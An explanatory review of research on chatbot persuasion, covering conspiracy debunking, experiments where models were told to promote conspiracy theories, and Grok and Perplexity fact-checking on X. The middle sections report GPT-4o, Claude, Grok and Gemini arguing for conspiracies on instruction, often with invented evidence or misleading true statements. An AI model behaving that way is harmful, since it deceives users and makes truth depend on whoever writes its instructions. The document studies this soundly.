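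A standard fact sheet lowered belief much less than a debunking conversation did in two experiments reported in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). Participants read 15 sourced facts about a recent shooting, had a debunking conversation about it, or had an unrelated chat. The conversation lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the fact sheet in one experiment and 6.5 points more in the other. Subtracting these figures from the conversation's full effect suggests that the fact sheet lowered belief by only about 1 point.

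The two comparisons suggest that a chatbot's main advantage is that it can reply to what a particular person thinks. But the fact sheet was a weak comparison, because it listed what was known about the shooting without arguing against any particular theory. A well-written article that addressed the most common arguments for a theory would be a fairer comparison. On election rumours, static articles have done about as well as chatbots that delivered the same AI-written material. Tailoring probably helps most when people believe a theory for different reasons. For theories that rest on two or three familiar arguments, a good web page might do nearly as well and would be far easier to check for errors.

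This may also help explain why the untailored fact checks of 2023 did so little. Apart from the quality of the answers, the studies also differed in their participants. Everyone in the conspiracy experiments began as a believer, with an average rating of about 80, so their ratings could fall a long way.

### New, partisan and antisemitic theories

The 2024 participants could choose any theory, and many chose old ones such as the Kennedy assassination, for which an LLM's training data contain decades of rebuttals. Theories about very recent events are a harder test. Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran one experiment within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. It included 472 people with conspiratorial views of the event and used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. They ran a second within days of the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 1,042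 people who held conspiratorial views of that event, and used Gemini Pro 2.5.

Compared with an unrelated chat, the conversations lowered belief in conspiracy theories about the Trump shooting by 7.0 points and about the Kirk killing by 7.5. Almost nothing was known about the Trump gunman's motives at the time, and Gemini relied less on evidence than GPT-4 had with older theories. It more often urged patience while the facts were unclear, asked questions, and told people to look for credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and the arguments in those conversations looked more like the ones GPT-4 had used.

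Chatbots' trouble with breaking news also recurred in conversations about recent events. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, Gemini wrongly wrote that he had not been murdered. Only seven of those participants counted as conspiracy believers, so the errors had little effect on the results. The mistake is still alarming for anyone who wants to use a chatbot in the first days after a killing, because a false denial is just what someone who suspects a cover-up would expect from an AI.

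Antisemitic theories are a different kind of hard case because they are centuries old and bound up with prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in January 2025 on 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory. Belief fell by 13.1 points more than after an unrelated chat, about as much as for ordinary conspiracy theories. Participants' reasons varied so much that 60% of the claims supporting the "Great Replacement" theory were each made by only one person, which fits the idea that a standard rebuttal would miss most of them.

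The weakest results concern the claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. *Dialogues on Democracy*, by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, studied conservative Americans, most of whom had voted for Trump in 2020. In the preregistered analysis of the second study, a debunking conversation with GPT-4 Turbo lowered participants' belief that fraud had changed the result by 2.8 points and their confidence in their own statements by 3.1 points, compared with a chat about cats and dogs.

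Facts also mattered less consistently here. A conversation in which GPT-4o was forbidden to use facts lowered belief in decisive fraud by 3.3 points, at least as much as the factual conversation did, but it did not change people's confidence in their own statement.

| Theories | Model and date of the experiment | Fall in belief beyond an unrelated chat (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's choice | GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 16.8 |
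| Participant's choice | GPT-4 Turbo, February–March 2024 | 12.3 |
| Participant's choice | GPT-5.2, published November 2026 | 13.1 |
| Antisemitic theories | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, January 2025 | 13.1 |
| Killing of Charlie Kirk | Gemini Pro 2.5, September 2025 | 7.5 |
| Trump assassination attempt | Gemini Pro 1.5, July 2024 | 7.0 |
| Fraud in the 2020 election | GPT-4 Turbo, before the 2024 election | 2.8 to 3.1 |

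GPT-5.2 did no better at lowering belief in conspiracy theories than GPT-4 Turbo had about two years earlier. The samples differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no sign that stronger models are rapidly getting better at debunking.

Among the 2024 participants who discussed fraud in the 2020 election, belief fell by 10.6 points, so the bottom row doesn't prove that party loyalty prevents the method from working. Those participants came from a general sample and had picked the theory themselves, whereas Hopkins and colleagues recruited conservatives and asked all of them about the election. It's unclear which of these differences matters.

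Direct comparisons of Democrats and Republicans have not found a reliable gap. Party made no significant difference in the Trump, Kirk or antisemitism experiments. With GPT-5.2, the effect was 4.5 points smaller among Republicans, but the interval ran from 10 points smaller to 1 point larger. These experiments could easily have missed a moderate gap.

### People who were not persuaded

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) describe what participants who resisted persuasion wrote in the published transcripts of the 2024 experiments. Resistance was strongest among the participants most invested in their theory. Some treated the chatbot as gullible, as if it believed whatever governments told it. Others were angry ("I can't argue with a computer"), and some argued that liberals program all AI chatbots.

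This leads Wardle and colleagues to think that experimenters may be crediting the arguments with an effect that depends on how people picture the chatbot, and to worry that the conversations hardened some people's beliefs. They also object that nobody controls the treatment, since GPT-4 Turbo produced 1.4 million words from a one-paragraph prompt.

The last objection is somewhat weaker now, because the effect has appeared with several prompts and with models from three companies. The objection about how people picture the chatbot is partly right, since trust in AI changes the size of the effect, but it can't explain why the same chatbot lost most of its effect without the facts. It is harder to rule out that the conversations strengthen some people's beliefs. Costello and colleagues estimated the effect for people with many combinations of traits and found that belief fell for every combination,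 by 6.6 to 20.5 points. This makes it unlikely that the conversations backfire on a whole type of person, though they could still backfire on scattered individuals.

Results from debunkbot.com, a public website that the researchers set up, also raise doubts. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, looked at visitors who finished a conversation there and let researchers use their data. Of these, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% didn't change and 17% became more certain. The most common pair of certainty ratings, given by 9%, was 100 both before and after the conversation.

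The visitors were a different group from the participants in the *Science* experiments, although some people have taken this for a reanalysis of those experiments. They came to the site by choice, most were Democrats, many had advanced degrees, and some were obviously joking. The site also invited them to test their beliefs against an AI, which makes the conversation sound like a contest. Without a control group, there is no way to know how many of the 17% would have given a higher second rating anyway. The figures do show that, outside a paid survey, a sizeable share of people finish a debunking conversation with their belief unchanged.

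### Politeness, volunteers and social pressure

Participants could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and lowered their ratings to please them, which psychologists call a demand effect. Rabb and colleagues controlled for this by adding a group that read only a notice calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory. The notice made the researchers' view clear but gave no evidence. It lowered belief by about 4 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the debunking conversation lowered belief by 9.3 points more than the notice did.

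*Just the Facts* also suggests that participants weren't merely complying. Those told the AI's aim in advance didn't change their answers more than the others, as people eager to comply should have. Eight minutes with an AI that keeps arguing may still put more pressure on people to give in than a one-line notice does. The follow-up surveys are better evidence against compliance, because few people would keep pretending to agree for weeks out of politeness.

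How much of the change lasts is less certain than the 2024 result suggests. In the antisemitism experiment, average belief fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 after it and was 70.3 about five weeks later, so four-fifths of the fall remained. But belief in the control group had also fallen by then, and after adjusting for this, Rabb and colleagues estimated that 49% of the original effect remained. The 2024 finding of no decay also compared people with their own earlier ratings, so it may overstate how much of the lasting change was due to the conversation.

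The effects on attitudes and behaviour are patchier:

- People in the 2024 experiments became more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory, but not significantly less willing to join a protest in support of it.
- The antisemitism conversations did not improve attitudes towards Jews overall. They did among the 266 participants who began with an unfavourable view, by 7.3 points.
- The Kirk conversations didn't reduce support for political violence, which was already low.
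- Two months after the Trump conversations, participants were less likely than the control groups to suspect a cover-up of a second assassination attempt. The Kirk conversations had no such effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan.

The participants are also unusual in having agreed to talk. This is less of a problem than it could be, because they didn't know when they signed up that the survey concerned conspiracy theories, and few left once they found out. But they were being paid to stay, and some still left. In the Trump experiment, 32 people abandoned the debunking conversation, 3 abandoned the unrelated chat, and none abandoned the fact sheet. The effect remained when those who left were counted as unchanged, but under the most pessimistic assumptions about them, the advantage over the fact sheet was no longer certain. Outside a survey, a believer can close the window without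 losing any payment, or never open it. Costello and colleagues doubt that many entrenched believers will seek out such a chatbot.

A deeper objection is that people may hold a conspiracy theory more to show which group they belong to than because they think it is true, in which case evidence should hardly move them. The GPT-5.2 experiment asked participants how many of the people close to them agreed with the theory. Among the quarter with the most agreement around them, belief fell by 7.3 points more than in the control group, and the effect showed no clear trend as agreement increased. This is evidence against the strong version of the objection. But people whose friends agree with them don't necessarily need the belief to keep those friends, and giving an anonymous rating carries no social risk. Someone might lower their rating from 90 to 70 and still repeat the theory to friends.

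### Lower belief is not better discernment

Most of these studies measure only how far belief in a falsehood falls, not how well people tell true claims from false ones. A conversation that made people doubt everything would also lower belief in the falsehood. The ban on facts makes it unlikely that general doubt explains the whole effect, but it doesn't test whether people became more doubtful in general.

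The January 2024 experiment included a small direct test of discernment. Participants rated three true conspiracy theories, including the tobacco industry's, alongside 15 false ones. The debunking conversation improved discernment between the two sets by 1.5 points, with an interval from just below zero to 3.0. This gain narrowly misses statistical significance and would be very modest even if real. The researchers suggest participants may have rated the true items carelessly because they appeared in the middle of a long run of false ones. None of the conversations had been about these items, so the test measured side effects and doesn't show what would happen if an LLM argued against a true belief.

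Perhaps 20 people, 1.2% of participants, happened to provide that test by naming a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. Their belief rose slightly relative to the control group, and this effect differed significantly from the effect on other theories. With so few people, the true effect could have been anything from a large increase to a large decrease.

The researchers found these cases by asking GPT-4 Turbo to rate how plausible each theory was. This method would miss a true conspiracy that the model classifies as false, perhaps because the evidence came out after its training ended. Such cases are the dangerous ones, because a model is unlikely to argue hard against a conspiracy it identifies as real.

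A professional fact-checker examined 128 of GPT-4 Turbo's claims, drawn from sample conversations on 11 kinds of theory, and rated 127 true and one misleading. The checker found no political bias. These results suggest that the claims in the 2024 conversations were mostly accurate, although 128 claims are a tiny part of 1.4 million words, and true statements can still mislead by what they omit. The results also may not apply to an LLM with different instructions. The researchers chose in advance which side GPT-4 Turbo would take, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that belief increases when an LLM argues for a conspiracy theory instead.

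## The same persuasion used to promote conspiracy theories, January 2026

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello and colleagues, January 2026) compares debunking conversations with what the researchers call "bunking" conversations, in which an LLM is instructed to argue that a conspiracy theory is true.

The 2,724 participants were American adults who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. Only people who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on the 0–100 scale could continue. Participants in the 2024 debunking study had started at about 80, which left little room for belief to rise. GPT-4o was then randomly assigned to argue for or against each participant's theory. In the first two experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence whichever side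 it argued. A typical conversation lasted five or six minutes.

The researchers preregistered the first two experiments. The third repeated the second with different instructions and was not preregistered separately, so they label its results exploratory.

### Belief moved about as far in either direction

The first experiment involved 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.7 points on average when GPT-4o argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size wasn't statistically significant. Standard GPT-4o was about as persuasive in the second experiment, with 814 people, so its usual safeguards gave little protection.

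Participants were randomly assigned, so the gap of nearly 26 points between the two groups is good evidence that the side the AI argued mattered. It's less certain how much of the gap came from promoting the conspiracy theories and how much from debunking them. No group had an unrelated chat for comparison, so a general drift in people's second ratings would make one effect look larger and the other smaller.

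Debunking did produce more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved 40 points or more in the intended direction, compared with 8% in the promoting group. The difference may be partly due to where people started. Someone who starts at 65 has room to fall by 40 points but not to rise by 40, and the average participant started somewhat above 50, judging by figures from the third experiment.

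People rated the promoting AI as more informative and collaborative than the debunking AI, and the promoting AI also increased their trust in AI more. Costello and colleagues repeat this finding in a later version of the paper, but their pooled figures there favour the debunking AI in conversations where the model followed its instructions. The two results are hard to reconcile, though neither suggests that people reliably noticed when an AI was misleading them.

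People may need outside feedback to notice that an LLM is consistently wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people reasoning questions and then had them discuss five of the questions with an LLM that defended an assigned answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they relied on a consistently accurate LLM 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong LLM persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. Arguing for the truth made the LLM more persuasive only when people were already very confident in their own answer. The conspiracy experiments excluded confident people, and people who discuss a topic like the Kennedy assassination don't learn the right answer immediately afterward.

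Corrections in the conspiracy experiments brought participants' belief below its starting point. After a conversation in which the AI promoted a conspiracy theory, participants read a notice that it might have used false information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. This second chat was in effect a debunking conversation, which helps explain the drop in belief. Everyone also received the correction within minutes, which rarely happens outside an experiment.

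### An instruction to be accurate

In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers no longer allowed standard GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The promoting effect shrank to 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 6.6), about a third of its size in the first experiment. The debunking effect did not change significantly.

When GPT-4o was told to promote a conspiracy theory, it failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of conversations. Often it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Even when GPT-4o followed its instructions, it was only 57% as persuasive as the version without safeguards.

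A rough calculation from Costello and colleagues' figures suggests that belief rose by about 8 points in the conversations where GPT-4o argued for the theory. Weaker arguments therefore account for about 6 of the 9 points lost since the first experiment, and the conversations where GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory account for about 3. Costello and colleagues, however, attribute the loss largely to the conversations where it didn't argue for the theory.

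The instruction also gave debunking a small advantage in comparable conversations where GPT-4o complied. The promoting effect was 3.1 points smaller than the debunking effect, with an interval from just above zero to 6.1 points.

Accurate claims can still support a false conclusion. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, an LLM with web search, rated the accuracy of the AI's claims in all three experiments. Even in the first experiment, when GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, only 26.5% of its claims promoting conspiracy theories were rated false, compared with 11.8% of its claims debunking them. In the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting conspiracy theories, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments.

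Using true statements to mislead is called paltering. For instance, no plane hit World Trade Center Building 7, which collapsed on the afternoon of 9/11. Someone who hears only that might suspect explosives, because they wouldn't know that fires had burned in the building for hours. (This example doesn't come from the transcripts.) A fact-checker that rates claims one at a time would mark the statement true. To catch the deception, it would have to consider what the argument omits, which is much harder.

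### Are more persuasive models less accurate?

Two studies of political persuasion from December 2025 help to explain why people can be persuaded of false conclusions about as easily as true ones. The larger, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), analysed more than 91,000 conversations in which 19 LLMs tried to change British adults' views on 707 political issues. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be persuasive. Methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it produce more checkable claims.

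They often made those claims less accurate, too. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the instruction to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the trade-off wasn't universal:

| Change to the model or its instructions | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
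| Llama models, with a second model choosing the most persuasive reply | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models, trained on examples of persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, told to use fabricated information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

Among models with the same later training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that a larger number of inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive.

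David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." His explanation is that a model pushed to produce many facts eventually runs out of good ones. The evidence fits this, but telling Llama to fabricate made only another 2.5% of its claims inaccurate, which is too small a change to show much about how persuasive falsehoods are.

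The other study, by Lin and colleagues, used chatbots to promote candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The researchers told the chatbots to stay factual, but this didn't guarantee accuracy. Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

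In the American experiment, which had 2,306 participants, the less accurate side moved voters less. A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, while a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Donald Trump (Waldron, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026). The candidates and their voters differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of accuracy. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), but voters in a real campaign may not.

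An AI also has an advantage over people because it can supply more information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several LLMs with elite competitive debaters. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. Even after the debaters had practised against the AI, it beat them by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. The same advantage would presumably help an AI that argues for a falsehood, and a human fact-checker replying by hand would struggle to keep up.

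### Newer models and the choice of side

The later version of Costello and colleagues' paper adds a fourth experiment, with 1,272 people and four models newer than GPT-4o. All four models kept their standard safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they were told to promote the conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims among those supporting its assigned side | Average change in belief (points) |
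|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini and raised belief in conspiracy theories at least as much, which supports Rand's view that lies are not especially persuasive. When instructed to debunk the theories, Claude, Grok and Gemini lowered belief by 17 to 25 points.

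GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and sometimes refused the task. A capable model can therefore resist an instruction to mislead, but the results for the other three models show that developers' standard safeguards don't reliably produce this resistance.

Debunking had a clearer advantage over promotion in what people said they would post than in what they believed. Participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. After promoting conversations with Claude or Grok, the proportion who would share a supportive post rose by only about 9 points, narrowly missing statistical significance for both models.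 Gemini produced no detectable change. Perhaps people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. But the posts were imaginary, so the experiment can't establish that the same difference would appear on a real platform.

Costello and colleagues pooled the four experiments and found no reliable link between people's political identification and how easily the AI persuaded them. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in whichever direction it argued, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Greater trust in AI could therefore make debunking more effective but also leave people more exposed to a chatbot that misleads them.

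Except with GPT-5.2, how far persuasion favoured the truth depended on the operator, meaning whoever deploys the model and writes its instructions. Even a model instructed to be accurate could still mislead people with true statements. GPT-5.2's resistance came from its developer, OpenAI, but an operator who wants to mislead people can choose a more compliant model. A company that both develops and runs a chatbot can change either its training or its instructions.

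## Who asks chatbots for fact checks and how often the answers are right, 2025–2026

Elon Musk owns both the social network X and xAI, the company that develops the chatbot Grok. X built Grok into its public conversations in March 2025, and people soon began asking it to check one another's posts. These requests are public, so researchers can see who asks, whose posts they question and what Grok answers.

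### How a fact check on X works

A user who doubts a post replies to it, tags @grok and asks something like "is this true?" Grok answers publicly under the question. Users can also tag Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web. The median wait for Grok was 2.7 minutes in spring 2025 (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, *Asking Grok*, 2026). By early 2026, it was 59 seconds for fact-checking requests (Wack and Warren, *Fact-check?*, 2026).

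Bobek and colleagues collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from its first 12 weeks on X and used another LLM, Gemma 3, to sort them by purpose. About 18% of the messages asked Grok to verify something, and another 37% asked for information. The rest included arguments, jokes and small talk. Fewer than half of all the messages were in English.

The median request for verification came six hours after the post appeared. Still, among posts that eventually carried a Community Note (a correction that X's users write and rate), 86% had a request to Grok before the note appeared. The median Grok reply got only 44 views and no likes, so a public fact check on X mostly helps the person who asked for it.

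Bobek and colleagues call Grok's adoption "widespread but shallow" because 77% of the users in their data asked it only one question. Their data can't really show that use is shallow. They sampled Grok's replies, and the sample must have been small, since DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* counted about 450,000 posts by Grok in four days of June 2025. Someone who consulted Grok every day could easily appear only once in such a sample.

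### Who asks, and whose posts they question

The fullest count comes from *@Grok Is This True?*, a February 2026 working paper by Renault, Mosleh and Rand. They gathered all English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025 and found 1,671,841, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Most of these requests concerned politics, economics and current events. The 7.6% share is less than half that in Bobek and colleagues' data, which covered other languages and a shorter period and used an LLM to read each message.

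Some people tag Grok to mock a post's author rather than to get an answer. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, and Claude Haiku 4.5 classed 24% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question.

Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok for fact checks, and Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity, according to Rand's summary of the working paper. The makeup of X's users can't explain both gaps, because both bots operate on X. Party may not be the direct cause, since the two bots' users could also differ in other ways, such as age or occupation.

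Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, who were about twice as likely as Democrats to be the target of a request. Both bots also rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often.

That last result does not by itself show that Republicans post more falsehoods or that the bots are biased against them. In the invented example below, an even-handed bot and a slanted one produce the same totals.

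| | Even-handed bot, Republican posts | Even-handed bot, Democratic posts | Slanted bot, Republican posts | Slanted bot, Democratic posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that are false | 50% | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| False posts that the bot calls false | 80% | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| True posts that the bot calls false | 20% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| All posts that the bot calls false | 50% | 35% | 50% | 35% |

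Researchers observe only the bottom row. To tell the two cases apart, they would need to know which posts were really false.

Other evidence makes it more likely that the parties' posts really do differ in accuracy. Professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people have also rated Republicans' posts less accurate. An earlier study by the same three researchers found the same pattern in Community Notes, and Indicator's *Effects of fact-checking interventions* suggests that right-leaning falsehoods may be more common online. Grok's verdicts also don't seem to reflect the influence of its owner, Elon Musk. Mantzarlis reports in *Who gets Grokked the most?* (2026) that Grok relies on sources Musk has disparaged, including Wikipedia and Reuters.

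But the shared sources also weaken this argument. If Grok, Perplexity and human fact-checkers all consult the same outlets, their judgments aren't independent, and a reader who distrusts those outlets has little reason to be persuaded when the judgments agree. The ratings also cover only posts that somebody chose to question, so they can't show how accurate Republicans' or Democrats' posts are in general.

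### How often the bots agree with fact-checkers

Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one bot called the post true and the other called it false. On the remaining third, at least one verdict fell between true and false.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts:

| Comparison | Agreement |
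|---|---|
| Grok's replies on X and fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity's replies on X and fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Grok-4 through its API and fact-checkers | 64% |
| Fact-checkers and one another | 64.0% |

These figures measure agreement with professional fact-checkers, not accuracy. When two fact-checkers disagree about a post, no bot can agree with both, so even a flawless bot would score well below 100%. The bots on X agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Grok-4 matched the fact-checkers' level of agreement when researchers used the API, which lets programmers send questions directly to a model. So some of Grok's trouble on X probably came from an older version of the model or from the way X had set it up, and a better version was already available.

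In a September 2026 revision of the paper, Wack and Warren report that, on 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap between the two rates fell from 9.5 points to 1.4. More than half of that change came from lower agreement among the fact-checkers in the new sample, so the new figures do not mainly show an improvement in Grok.

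Much of the disagreement is probably over posts that are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Wack and Warren had Perplexity's Sonar model judge posts that Grok had judged in early 2026. Sonar agreed with 84% of Grok's true verdicts and 80% of its false ones. Both rates are far above 52.6%, but they leave out Grok's mixed verdicts and the posts that Sonar couldn't resolve.

Grok also confirms claims far more often than ChatGPT did in 2023, when ChatGPT rated only three of 20 true headlines as true. Of the 24,439 posts for which Wack and Warren recovered an answer, Grok rated 40% true and 38% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20% and gave no verdict on the rest. Professional fact-checkers, who choose what to check, rated only 8% of claims true in a collection from 39 organizations. Confirming accurate news could be Grok's most useful trait, but only if its verdicts are right, and no human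 checked whether these posts were true.

Grok's answers are often hard for users to check. Only 30% named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches and 10% gave no grounds.

### What changed when people knew it was Grok

In the working paper's preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, LLM fact checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks had in earlier studies. GPT-3.5's answers had produced no such gain in DeVerna and colleagues' 2023 experiment.

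Democrats and Republicans responded differently to a fact check when told it came from Grok, but not when told it came from Perplexity. Trust in Grok was also highly polarized, according to Rand, who sees this as a first sign that AI is dividing along political lines as other media have, with different political groups relying on different AI fact-checkers.

This is better evidence of partisan discounting than the usage figures. People choose which bot to ask for many reasons, but here the split appeared when the researchers disclosed the bot's name. It also helps explain why Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference between an "AI tool" and a "human expert", since neither label suggests a political side the way "Grok" apparently does.

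People on X always know which bot is answering, so the named condition is closer to ordinary use. The experiment is less realistic in another way, because someone who tags Grok has chosen to consult it and presumably trusts it somewhat. The partisan split could be larger among bystanders who see the answer, or among people Grok contradicts in an argument.

The result for Perplexity is harder to interpret. People may have seen it as neutral, or many may never have heard of it and so had no opinion of it. If unfamiliarity prevented a split, one could appear as the company became better known. A smaller split for Perplexity might also have gone undetected, so finding a split only for the other bot doesn't prove that the two effects differ.

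### Fifteen models and 6,137 political claims

Researchers can measure accuracy more directly by using claims that professionals have already judged. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 LLMs from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. These included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, all much older than the leading models of late 2026. The main comparison used 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. For each claim, a model chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or said it didn't have enough information.

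The researchers scored the models with a measure called macro F1. For each rating, they calculated precision (how often the model was right when it used that rating) and recall (how many of the claims that PolitiFact had given that rating the model found). They combined the two as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the six ratings, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.17 if all six ratings were equally common.

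*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, found that standard models without search scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3. Models that reason before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found relevant sources, a surprisingly poor result given that PolitiFact's articles were on the web.

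The scores understate how accurate most users would find the models, because a model that answered "Mostly False" when PolitiFact rated a claim "False" got no more credit than one that answered "True". In an earlier study that reduced the ratings to true and false, GPT-3 was right nearly 70% of the time.

The researchers then built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave the model the three, six or nine summaries that best matched each claim. Scores rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o's reached 0.90.

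The researchers recommend curated evidence as a promising path, but each summary in the test ended with PolitiFact's verdict. A model that found the right summary only had to copy the answer, so the test shows little about whether LLMs can weigh evidence. It does show how much the scores depend on finding the right fact check, which is impossible if nobody has checked the claim yet. A harder version of the test would remove the verdicts from the summaries and measure how far the scores fall.

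DeVerna and colleagues also found that nearly 99% of the sources the search-enabled models cited met the credibility standard of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The sources leaned left overall, even with PolitiFact excluded. The researchers measured each site's lean by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared it more on Twitter, so an accurate site popular with Democrats would count as left-leaning. The skew therefore isn't evidence that the answers were wrong, although a Republican who looks at the list of sources may well see a slant.

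### False stories and partisan sources in 2026

Newer chatbots did fairly well on foreign propaganda, correctly debunking false stories about three-quarters of the time, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. The questions were based on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Half the questions were neutral ("did this happen?") and half assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?").

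Russian forces shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines. The chatbots challenged false stories more often than the first page of search results did. This comparison is more useful than one with a perfect fact-checker, because most people would otherwise use a search engine. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories they covered, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

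NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Google objected that many supposed failures gave useful context and links, and that the questions were unlike what people normally ask. The first objection has some merit for people who read the full answer, but less for those who stop after two lines.

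The British charity Full Fact (2026) got less encouraging results that August. Several models gave it misinformation about fake images and false claims circulating online, and some did so even after Full Fact had published articles on them. This fits the PolitiFact results, in that a chatbot can miss a correct answer even when it is on the web.

Chatbots also cite partisan websites made to look like independent local news, known as "pink slime" sites. In September 2026 NewsGuard tested seven chatbots on candidates and issues in the US midterm elections that 12 of these sites had covered. The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 48.2% of 168 answers and mentioned that the source was partisan in only one, according to Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). ChatGPT cited them most often (in 70.8% of its answers) and Grok least often (29.2%).

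Those percentages would probably be far lower in everyday use, because NewsGuard built its questions around the sites' own coverage. They also don't measure errors, since a partisan site can report a fact correctly. But in 7.7% of answers, pink slime sites were the only sources cited in the text. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones. NewsGuard's analysts think this may be because the left-leaning sites publish far more, which a reader who noticed the imbalance could not easily know.

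### Grok during two wars involving Iran

A war is about the hardest test for an AI fact-checker because events move quickly, much of the supposed evidence is pictures, and few fact checks are available at first.

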